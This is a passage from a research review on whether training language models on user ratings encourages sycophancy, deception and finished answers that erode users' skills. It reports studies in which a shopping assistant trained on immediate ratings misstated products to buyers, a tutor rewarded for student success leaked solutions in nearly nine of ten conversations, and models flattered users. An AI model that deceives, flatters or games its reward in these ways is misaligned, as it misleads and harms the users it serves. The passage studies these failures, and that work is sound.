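A shopper who needs an 8K television and pays $1,000 for one, when another 8K set costs $800, gets a utility of 0.8. If she buys a 4K set because the assistant said it was 8K, she gets −1.

Training the Llama-2-7B shopping assistant on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed average utility below zero, so its simulated users would have done better to buy nothing. When the simulated users learned what they had bought before rating the assistant, satisfaction and utility rose together. The researchers also tested the models outside shopping, on a benchmark of truthfulness and related qualities. The model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43 for avoiding false statements, against 0.44 before training,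 while the model trained with this hindsight scored 0.50. The damage from immediate ratings therefore stayed mostly within the shopping task, at least on this measure.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and assigned each to a shopping assistant trained in one of the two ways. The participants worked through a scenario, decided whether to buy the product, and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the assistant again, and chose whether to keep the product.

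| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The 0.05 gap in the first row is well within chance for about 100 people per assistant, so companies could not have used the ratings they usually collect to tell these two assistants apart. If anything, those ratings would have favoured the worse one. The training that harmed the people in this study also did not make them more satisfied in the moment, although it had made the simulated users more satisfied.

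The study fits claim 4 better than the booking experiment does, because its final test used real people. But the loss came from false statements about products. Participants learned the truth moments later from a single message, and a company could not reveal a loss of skill that way.

### A tutor rewarded for its student's success

The third experiment dealt directly with answer-giving, and it used no approval signal at all. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to tutor a simulated student in mathematics. The student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose 10,000 training problems that this student model could solve between 1% and 60% of the time. Tutor and student talked for up to 16 turns, and the student then tried the problem several times. The tutor's reward for the whole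 conversation was

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ.

Here r_sol is the share of the student's attempts that reach the right answer. The term r_ped is 1 if every automated judge accepts the conversation as good teaching and 0 if any judge rejects it, for example because the tutor gave the solution away. The number λ sets the penalty for a rejection.

Suppose the student succeeds 90% of the time after being told the answer and 50% of the time after a hint. With no penalty, the tutor earns 0.9 for telling and 0.5 for hinting. With a penalty of λ = 0.75 for telling, it earns 0.15 for telling and still earns 0.5 for hinting. Hinting earns more whenever λ is larger than the difference in success rates, here 0.4. The penalty accounts for a drawback of giving the answer that a reward for immediate success leaves out, but the researchers chose its size by hand and did not base it on measured skill loss.

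The researchers tested the tutors on 500 new problems and used a model from a different family to judge whether each tutor had leaked the solution.

| Tutor | Conversations with a leaked solution | Rise in student's success after the conversation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 11.3 |
| λ = 0 (success only) | 89.5% | 36.2 |
| λ = 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 |
| λ = 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 |
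| λ = 1.0 | 18.4% | 24.7 |
| λ = 1.25 | 15.1% | 29.1 |
| λ = 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 |

When only the student's success counted, the tutor gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations. Some tutors with little or no penalty for leaking also left the student only a trivial last step, such as adding 2 and 3. With the strongest penalty, the tutor leaked far less than before training, and its student still improved more than the untrained tutor's student did. The drop in improvement from 36.2 to 21.2 points may not mean that the student learned less, because it answered the same problem with the conversation still available and could copy a leaked solution. Rewarding success on a different problem would prevent this copying, and *The Assistance Dilemma* went further by rewarding what a student can do alone afterwards.

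Teaching the tutor to hold back had little effect on its own problem-solving ability on most tests. In one version with a strict penalty, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 86.1% on primary-school word problems and from 75.4% to 73.6% on competition problems. On a separate tutoring benchmark, though, problem-solving accuracy fell from 0.87 before training to 0.79 at λ = 0.75 and 0.83 at λ = 1.25. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe the method as preserving ability, which is fair for the first set of tests but too generous for the tutoring benchmark.

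They also fine-tuned a model on examples, which is the more common method, using only conversations that the judges had accepted. That tutor leaked solutions 36.0% of the time, more than the untrained model, and its accuracy on competition problems dropped to 66.0%. At least in this case, rewarding a model for good teaching worked better than training it on examples.

The researchers did not test these tutors with real students. They used one simulated student and one subject, and they say the proper measure of learning is a delayed test on new problems. The study shows that a developer can make a model hold back answers by changing its reward, but not whether people learn more as a result.

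*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) did run its experiment with people. It tested driving assistance that shares control of a simulated car and takes into account the learner's progress as well as the task. The system estimates how much a learner could gain in a situation by comparing how well drivers handle it with and without help. It then steers her towards situations where the difference is large and takes less control once she is there. The researchers compared this method with ordinary shared control and with unassisted practice in 60 people, 30 for racing and 30 for parallel parking.

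After racing practice, people who had used the new method improved their unassisted lap times about five times as much as people who had used ordinary shared control. People who practised alone improved the most, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice as those using the new method. In parking, clear gains in skill appeared mainly when drivers started from an unfamiliar angle. Each group had only ten people, and the final test came within the same hour, so the study provides little evidence about lasting skill. The method also needs a record of how people perform without help, which chat assistants lack. Srivastava and colleagues suggest extending it to programming, where an assistant could vary whether it offers a word, a line or a whole function.

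### Where the habit of answering comes from

A developer can accept all these results and still object that users' requests, example responses and rewards for correct results would lead a model to give finished answers even without training on user approval.

The tutoring experiment gives this objection its best support. Rewarding the model for the student's correct answers raised leakage from 29.3% to 89.5%, even though no user or rater expressed a preference. Ordinary correctness training rewards the assistant's own answer, not a student's, but in both cases giving a complete solution is the surest way to earn the reward.

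Requests only partly explain why models give away answers, because models often do so even when instructed to teach. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues compared their tutor with general models given such instructions. GPT-4o leaked solutions in 35.2% of conversations, DeepSeek V3 in 46.6% and the largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, in 61.0%. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026), another attempt to train a tutor that asks questions, also describes existing tutoring systems as mostly delivering answers. Neither study identifies the cause. LearnLM, Google's specialised tutoring model, shows that a developer can largely remove the habit, since one version leaked solutions in only 0.9% of conversations. However, its students improved by just 4.3 points, which may mean that it withholds too much.

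Researchers disagree about what preference training adds to a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this the biggest question about the method, says it is still hard to answer, and gives a change in style as the most compelling explanation. If so, rewarding approval may affect the tone and layout of a solution more than whether the model gives one. But the line between style and substance is unclear here, since whether a reply opens with a question to the user or with the result could count as either.

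The closest attempt to separate the causes is a study of sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examined 741 saved versions of 30 open models, from early pre-training to release. Huang and Cai gave each version a short moral story and a verdict it had supposedly already reached, then had the user disagree. They measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, an openly documented model, this figure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 when the developers introduced instruction-style text late in pre-training, before any preference training. Across 29 of the models, the figure typically changed by about 0.11 between the end of pre-training and release, rising in some models and falling in others.

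This counts against the idea that approval creates the tendency to yield. Approval may not create the tendency to give answers either, since the text that models learn from contains many solved problems. But Huang and Cai also found that later training largely determined which questions a model yielded on. For Tülu-3 8B, another open model, the version saved after preference training cut the remaining error in predicting the final pattern by 85%, compared with 19% for a related model from the same starting point. Part of that difference presumably reflects how close the preference stage is to the finished model. Still, approval could change who receives finished answers without changing their overall share, as it did with the easily pleased therapy users.

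No published experiment appears to have separated these causes for answer-giving. Such an experiment would train several versions of one pre-trained model on the same requests. Some versions would learn from worked solutions and others from hints. Within each group, versions would also be rewarded for correct results, for high user ratings, for both or for neither. Researchers would then count how often each version gave a complete solution to people who had asked for one and to people who had asked for help learning. If the versions trained with ratings gave no more solutions than the rest, this part of the argument would fail. All the studies above would also need repeating with larger, newer models, since most of the models they trained had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were released in 2023 or 2024.

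Even if user approval did not create the habit of giving away answers, it could make the habit hard to remove. A developer who trained an assistant to offer hints might see its ratings drop in an A/B test and abandon the change. Researchers could test this with the tutor that leaks only 5.4% of solutions, by continuing its training on ratings from real students who want to learn and measuring whether the leak rate rises back towards 29.3%.

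## Rating data and preference models: what they favour

Simulated users approve of whatever the experimenter specifies, so evidence for claim 2 has to come from real people's ratings. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has analysed more than half a million of them. Its analysis shows what users approve of in a live product, though it was not a study of skill. It also tests whether a preference model passes that approval on to the assistant, which bears on claim 4.

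### What Claude's users rated highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could leave people less in charge of their own lives. In their terms, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for these outcomes:

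- Reality distortion potential arises when a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance because the assistant confirms that her neighbour is spying on her.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when she leaves moral judgements to the assistant, for instance by asking it whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion potential arises when she hands over decisions or actions that ought to express her values, for instance by sending her partner a message that the assistant wrote.

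A Claude model graded each conversation on each measure as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. Among 1.5 million ordinary conversations from a week in December 2025, the most common severe problem was reality distortion potential, which appeared in 0.076% of them. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least one kind of moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

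The researchers sampled 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 in which the user had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users chose thumbs-up 79.8% of the time overall, and more often than that in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion.

Some transcripts also contained signs that the distortion had taken effect. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted on the assistant's value judgements or followed its directions against their own values gave ratings well below average. These users often expressed regret. One said of a message she had sent that "it wasn't me". The grading model counted regret as one of the signs, so the low ratings are partly a result of how the researchers selected the conversations.

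Even so, the contrast suggests that thumbs ratings can reflect harm that users discover before they rate, but users can seldom discover a loss of skill that early.

### How far the ratings reveal a preference

Above-average ratings do not necessarily mean that users preferred the distortion. Each user rating applies to one response, but the grading model assessed the conversation leading up to it, and nobody rated an alternative response without the distortion. Suppose people who ask about their relationships give a thumbs-up 85% of the time whatever the assistant writes, and everyone else does so 79% of the time. If distortion is more common in conversations about relationships, conversations with more distortion would get higher ratings even if no user preferred it.

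Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all subject areas, which partly answers this. But people who want a verdict on their marriage may rate more generously than people who want to think aloud about it, and a check by subject would miss that.

Timing could also contribute. The researchers compared flagged conversations with one baseline for the whole period, but the share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Flagged conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025. The average thumbs-up rate was 77.8% up to that May and 82.9% afterwards. If flagged conversations were twice as common in the later months, users would have given them a thumbs-up about 80.7% of the time even with no preference for them, nearly one percentage point above the baseline. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this effect.

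The paper includes a second, weaker kind of evidence about users' preferences. For each subject, the researchers correlated its monthly share of rated conversations with its monthly rate of flagged ones. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health, −0.45 for education and research, and −0.92 for software development. Strong correlations are easy to get here because the data cover only about 14 months and many of the figures drift steadily in one direction. Sharma and colleagues also point out that mental health could show a positive correlation even if users disliked distortion in every subject, as long as they disliked it less in mental health than in the others.

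These problems leave only a modest conclusion. If users had found the distortion obvious and unpleasant, their ratings should have shown it, but did not. The equivalent finding for skill would be that users do not rate finished answers lower. That would not be enough to support Claim 2, which holds that users rate finished answers above skill-building help for the same request.

### Where skill fits in

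Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill is not in itself disempowering. Their example is a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count a lost skill as disempowering only when the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values, or act on them.

The method reflects this definition. A first filter removes purely technical conversations, and the grading scheme assigns "none" for action distortion when the assistant helps only with technical or low-stakes tasks. The woman who typed "answer?" under a fraction problem would therefore be in the unflagged majority, and her thumbs-up would help raise the baseline. The comparison can't show whether users favour finished answers in mathematics or programming, because it doesn't separate those answers from the rest.

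Scripted messages come closest to the kind of help at issue, because users who send them skip the practice in talking to another person. Action distortion potential arose most often when the assistant wrote the whole message for the user. In one cluster of conversations, users asked for romantic messages 50 to 100 times or more and sent them with little or no change. Conversations with action distortion potential earned above-average ratings, which gives claim 2 some support. But the category also covers decisions about money, medicine and careers, and the ratings do not separate scripts from the rest.

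The researchers also graded "reliance and dependency", one of four conditions they expected to make disempowerment more likely. The others were vulnerability, attachment to the AI, and treating it as an authority. At the severe level, a user might write that she cannot get through her day without the assistant. This measure mixes dependence with emotional reliance. It also comes from a single conversation, so it can't show how well the user would do if she had kept practising. Conversations with more reliance had more potential for distortion, but the comparison of ratings covers only distortion, so it doesn't show whether people who rely heavily on Claude rate it more highly.

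The case that matters most for skill can involve no distortion. In a comment on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a post on the forum LessWrong that announced the paper, one reader asked how to score good advice that gradually erodes a person's habit of deciding for herself, and suspected that such cases might even be the majority. The three measures would not detect them, because the advice is accurate and the user would endorse it.

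### Testing a preference model with best-of-N selection

Users' approval can change an assistant only if it affects the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested this with best-of-N selection, in which an assistant writes N responses to the same request and the researchers keep the one a preference model scores highest. A larger N gives the preference model more influence over the result. Researchers can use this method to see which behaviour the model's scores would encourage, without retraining the assistant.

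The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending in a message that invited distortion, such as a request to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. They used a smaller model, instructed to validate and direct the user, to find the 360 conversations most likely to draw out a distorting response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each, and Opus 4.5 judged whether each response supported the distortion. The preference model under test was about the size of Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

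For comparison, the researchers also simulated a preference model that always picked a distorting response when one was available and another that always avoided one when it could. If half of an assistant's responses are distorting, picking the best of five responses (N = 5) yields a distorting one 97% of the time with the first model and 3% with the second. Selecting by the standard model's scores barely changed the rate of distorting responses, even at N = 32.

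A flat result at N = 32 is informative because choosing the highest-scoring response magnifies small biases in the preference model. Suppose half the responses are distorting and score slightly higher on average, so that the model ranks the distorting response first in 64% of random pairs containing one of each kind. If scores are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 32 responses would be distorting about 74% of the time. A consistent bias of that size should have been visible.

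The preference model did favour the distorting response in individual cases, and the paper prints four pairs chosen to illustrate this. The last column applies the usual formula for preference scores, assuming Anthropic's model follows it.

| User's request | Score of distorting response | Score of other response | Implied share of raters choosing the distorting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Just decide for me" what to do next on a busy day | 0.838 | −0.139 | 73% |
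| Whether to give in to a toddler's tantrum | 1.246 | 0.559 | 67% |
| How to handle a daughter's outburst during a divorce | 1.852 | 1.226 | 65% |
| Whether to send a message to a roommate | 1.026 | 0.626 | 60% |

In the first pair, the user has a report due at five and has not eaten by early afternoon. Both responses tell her to eat and then go back to the report. The distorting one gives orders, while the other says she knows her situation best and asks which option sounds more doable. She had asked the assistant to decide, so the distorting response may have scored higher because it did what she asked. Both responses also contain the whole answer, so even this pair does not compare a finished answer with a hint.

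The experiment weakens the case that training on user ratings makes assistants distort more. Claude's users gave above-average ratings to distorting conversations, yet a preference model from the same company did not consistently favour distorting responses. One possible reason is that thumbs ratings compare different people having different conversations, while a preference model compares responses to the same request. If the high ratings came from generous raters, they did not reflect a preference between responses that the model could learn. Alternatively, training for honesty and harmlessness may have cancelled a real user preference for distorting responses. In that case, a developer who relied more heavily on user ratings could still get an assistant that distorts more.

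The result gives little reassurance either, because the preference model did not penalise distortion, so an assistant that already distorted would continue to do so. The lack of an average preference across 360 prompts could also hide a preference for distortion on some prompts and against it on others. Sharma and colleagues found that the grading was noisy and sometimes depended on whether a response added a phrase such as "you know best". They conclude that the true effect may be smaller than the measured one, but random grading errors would also make a real preference harder to detect.

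Best-of-N selection is also milder than reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that it moves a model much less far from its starting point. Selection can only choose among responses the assistant already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can make rare responses common. The textbook describes how optimizing hard for an imperfect reward often improves a model at first and then makes it worse. A test with 32 samples may stop before the decline begins.

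### Length, compliance and worked detail

A preference model could favour finished answers even with no leaning towards distortion, because it favours features they tend to have. Length is the best-studied of these. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe it as a shortcut, a feature that correlates with people's choices in the training data but isn't the reason for them. If the chosen responses are usually longer, the model can predict most choices by scoring length, and it will then score a long response highly even when the extra text is irrelevant. The paper also lists an agreeable tone and sycophancy as shortcuts.

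Their remedy, called PRISM, adds two penalties to the training of the preference model. One reduces the credit for telling two responses apart according to how they compare on the shortcut features. The other adds up, across a batch of responses, the squared correlation between the score r and each feature:

penalty = corr(r, length)² + corr(r, tone)² + …

The method penalises a preference model that consistently scores long responses higher, so the model has to base its predictions on something else. Ye and colleagues report that the method made preference models more accurate on unfamiliar data and the assistants trained with them less reliant on shortcuts.

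Protecting users' skills is difficult because developers must first decide what counts as a shortcut. Few would count completeness as one, because a complete answer is usually what the user wanted. Correcting for length would not remove a preference for complete answers either, since an answer as short as "49/120" can be complete.

Length bias therefore only loosely predicts the effect on skill. It favours a worked solution to the fraction problem over the one-line hint "What is a common denominator of 6 and 4?", but it also favours a patient explanation of common denominators, without the result, over "49/120" on its own.

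Compliance, meaning doing what the user asked, may matter more. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied two datasets in which people rated responses in their own conversations. Together they contain about 195,000 pairs of responses. One is called PRISM but is unrelated to Ye and colleagues' method of the same name. The researchers trained a small preference model 25 times on different subsets of each dataset, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 models and left out for the other five. They also labelled each response for 84 features, from politeness to sentence complexity, and identified which best explained whether the models succeeded or failed on each pair.

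Among the behaviours that Verhoeven and colleagues labelled with simple rules, full or partial compliance made the preferred response easiest for the models to identify. On new pairs of responses, the models relied too heavily on length and compliance. They also gave most weight to pairs in which users strongly preferred one response, at the expense of close calls. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that such models cannot yet judge quality where it depends on context.

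A hint fully complies with "help me understand this" but at best partly complies with "answer?". A preference model that rewards compliance would therefore favour hints for users who ask to learn and finished answers for users who ask for them, so learners who type only "answer?" would still get the solution.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) examines what drives a preference model's scores using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. GPT-4o described each feature based on the texts that activated it. The features associated with human preference included factual accuracy and technical competence, and one responded to structured, analytical text about calculation, programming or mathematics. A worked solution contains much more of this text than a short question does, which would favour the solution. But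 this inference rests on GPT-4o's description of one feature, and the paper did not compare solutions with hints.

### Raters who judge the teaching

People sometimes prefer a response that reveals less of the solution. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, asked four people with postgraduate training in computing to compare tutors' replies to students who had made a mistake in mathematics. In one exchange, the student had to work out 6 × 9 + 2 and answered 99. The raters preferred a reply that praised the attempt and asked, "What was your first step?" to one that reminded the student to multiply before adding and set out the order of the steps.

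After discussing their choices, the raters agreed on a ranking of six priorities. Factual accuracy came first, identifying the mistake second, and guiding the student step by step third. Withholding the final answer came fifth, and the raters thought a tutor should give the solution if hints had already failed.

The researchers then tested how often preference models agreed with these raters on 414 pairs of replies, where guessing would give 50%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose preference model with 8 billion parameters, agreed on 64%. Another general-purpose model, instructed by a written principle to favour hints over final answers, agreed on 68%. A model with only half a billion parameters, trained on examples of good and bad tutoring, agreed on 74%.

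Even the general-purpose model agreed with the raters more often than not, which suggests that preference models don't generally penalise good teaching. However, it missed part of what the raters valued. The responses in each pair differed in accuracy, clarity and tone as well as in how much of the answer they gave away, so the gap between 64% and 74% can't be attributed to a preference for finished answers.

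The study bears on claim 2 mainly because its raters were judging teaching on someone else's behalf, with no homework of their own to hand in. A student who had made the same mistake might have preferred the explanation to the question. A developer could use this difference by asking paid raters which response teaches better and training on their choices. Training would then take skill into account without waiting months for results, but the reward would reflect what the raters believe about teaching, which may not match what students learn.

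### The comparison still missing

No published study appears to have tested directly whether preference models score finished answers above hints for the same request. Such a test would need few resources. Researchers could take several hundred real requests in subjects such as mathematics, programming and writing, and write two versions of each, one in which the user only wants the task done and one in which she says she has an exam and wants to learn. For each version they would write a correct finished answer and a correct hint, similar in length, tone and quality of layout, so that no known shortcut could decide the result. They would then score every pair with several preference models. About 780 requests would give an 80% chance of detecting a model that favours the finished answer 55% of the time.

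A second stage would repeat the best-of-32 experiment and count how often the selected response gives the solution away. Tutoring research already offers ways to measure this. *PEARL* (2026), a method for training tutors, uses an automated judge to score answer leakage separately from accuracy and guidance. *Beyond Direct Answering* lists the key terms a pupil should discover for each question, such as "photosynthesis" for one on plant growth, so a researcher could count how many a reply reveals. That paper also rewards surface cues associated with children continuing the conversation, such as rhetorical questions. The test should leave those cues out, because a reply can contain them and still give away everything.

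If the preference models favoured finished answers even when the user had asked to learn, that would be the first direct support for claim 4 on skill. If they favoured hints for those users instead, the remaining risk would mostly be to people who want to learn but do not say so. Testing claim 2 would also require the people who made the requests to rate both replies. Comparing their ratings with the models' scores would show whether a preference for finished answers comes from users or from how developers train the models.

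## Sycophancy studies and how far they carry over to skill

Sycophancy researchers have tested whether people prefer replies that agree with them to replies that correct them, whether training then makes assistants agree more, and how the agreement affects the people who receive it. Similar research comparing finished answers with hints is missing. Some of the sycophancy results carry over to skill much better than others.

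### Agreement in preference data

The early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic. They tested five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it, and they sometimes gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

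The researchers tested whether human ratings could have taught these habits by analysing 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these labels. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and being more truthful also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

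The researchers also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a false belief. The preference model behind Claude 2 preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the user to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but for the most difficult false beliefs it chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers showed a similar pattern. The comparison favored the agreeing replies, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 candidates using a preference model's scores.

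The difference between the two kinds of correction may matter for skill. A correction could compete with flattery once it included an explanation. A hint can't always compete this way, because explaining every step turns it into a finished answer.

Newer data show a weaker preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how far each reply agreed with the user in 41,783 examples from three datasets. In Anthropic's crowdworker data, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. In Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries to study differences in values, they were 15.8% and 14.3%. The rest were ties.

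Much of the preference for agreement appeared when the user was right. When the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters still leaned towards the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy in personal advice, the preferred replies to 1,404 requests contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing. Raters therefore seem to reward a gentle manner more reliably than they reward bad advice, and the size of the effect depends on who rates and what the developer asks them to judge.

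### When training amplifies agreement

A small preference in the data need not stay small in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it grows. They treat training as a reweighting of the replies a model already writes:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β·r),

where r is the reply's reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(β·r) is higher among agreeing replies than among correcting ones. If β is small, it is enough to compare the average rewards of the two groups.

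Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its replies, and each agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher than each correcting one. Training raises the share of agreeing replies to 41% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 4.

The gap in rewards has to come from the raters, but the result depends on more than how often they choose agreement. It depends on the average log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the chance that raters choose a given agreeing reply over a given correcting one. If 90% of agreeing replies win 60% of their comparisons, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1%, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so gentle training on these choices would make the model agree less.

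Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting them, then scored all the replies with publicly available preference models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to another model's replies. As predicted, when the number of candidates grew, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the rest, which were the majority.

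The derivation holds for any behaviour that a reply either shows or doesn't, including giving the full solution. It implies that training changes a behaviour most when the model shows it about half the time. If an assistant already gives the full solution 95% of the time, the reward gap in the example above (with β = 1) raises the share only to 97%. If it does so half the time, the same gap raises the share to 62%. Someone who types only "answer?" is probably in the first case. Someone who asks for help learning may be in the second, since general-purpose models instructed to tutor give away the solution in some conversations and hold it back in others. The effect would therefore be largest for people who ask to learn.

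#### How much preference training adds

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that researchers have blamed the wrong training stage for sycophancy. They tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example responses, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it level or lower in the rest. Fine-tuning on examples made all three models more likely to echo users' opinions but less likely to abandon a correct answer.

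This fits the finding by Huang and Cai that agreement rises before preference training begins. It is also consistent with Shapira and colleagues, whose condition allows training to raise or lower agreement. It doesn't fully rule out human approval as a cause, because developers often take example responses from existing assistants, which may have learned from ratings.

Automatic checks may not solve the problem. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate of echoing users' opinions rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, then to 93.5% in the next stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify and did not rate agreement.

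### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, published in Science in March 2026 after a 2025 preprint) is the most thorough study of how sycophancy affects users. The researchers first measured how often 11 widely used models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts.

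On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to mean percentage points, since the human rate was 39% on the advice questions and zero on the Reddit posts, which were selected to make it zero. The models endorsed the writer in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts. These rates exclude replies that took no clear side. On the advice questions, that left a median of 885 replies per model, fewer than a third of the total.

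Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of the affirming assistant compared with the critical one, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

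| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the assistant's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

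Participants whom the assistant had made less willing to apologise also liked it better and were more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. In the other imagined-conflict experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the replies labelled as AI less, but those replies changed their minds just as much.

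Participants often described the affirming assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who considered their adviser more objective shifted their judgement further. Developers can't detect biased advice from the ratings of users who mistake agreement for impartiality.

"Dependence" in the paper's title means trust and the intention to return, which is closer to an engagement metric than to dependence on AI for a skill. The study did not test whether participants could do unaided what they had previously done with the assistant. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral assistant, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The gap in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery.

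*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does include an assistant that lays out several perspectives without taking a side. The effect in its title, that dealing with people feels harder, is closer to a loss of practice than anything Cheng and colleagues measured. But it concerns how conversations feel, and people can handle a conversation well even when they find it tiring.

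### Where flattery and finished answers differ

Flattery and finished answers both please the user before any harm appears, so a developer who trains on early ratings will tend to reward both. But the ratings fail for different reasons. A user who has just been told she was right to shout at her sister has been misled, and she could still find that out, perhaps when her sister stops calling. Some of Claude's users had already found out they were misled when they gave low ratings to advice they regretted following. The learner who was given the answer 49/120 has not been misled, so she has no error to discover.

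A correct finished answer is also immediately useful. A programmer gets a working function and a cook learns how much flour to use, whereas confirming a user's false belief usually gives her only a pleasant feeling. Finished answers are therefore harder to train away, because every reduction deprives someone of real help. Their usefulness may also make users prefer them more strongly than flattery, in which case sycophancy studies would underestimate the pressure toward skill loss. No one has measured the two preferences on the same scale.

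The difference also affects the remedy. Shapira and colleagues show that a developer can stop training from increasing agreement by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

corrected reward = r − λ·A,

where A is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and λ sets the size of the penalty, which applies only when the user's belief is false. They prove that, with the right λ, this changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing the increase. A similar penalty could apply to replies that give away a solution, as in the tutoring experiment. But a developer can compare a user's belief with the facts to decide when the first penalty applies. For the second, the developer would have to know how much this user will need the skill, which no fact about the problem can settle.

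Flattery is also easier to catch before release than skill loss. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an automated grader that considers whether the user's claim is true, and it agreed with the majority of human labellers on 275 of 299 examples. A developer can run such a grader on thousands of transcripts overnight. It could just as easily count how often the assistant gave finished answers, but transcripts don't show the loss of skill, so the developer wouldn't know how often the assistant should have held back.

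Rewarding accuracy should at least discourage the cruder forms of flattery, such as confirming that a wrong sum is right, although it did not restrain OLMo's agreement with opinions. It does not protect users' skills in the same way, because an assistant can also earn the reward by giving a finished answer instead of helping the user work it out.

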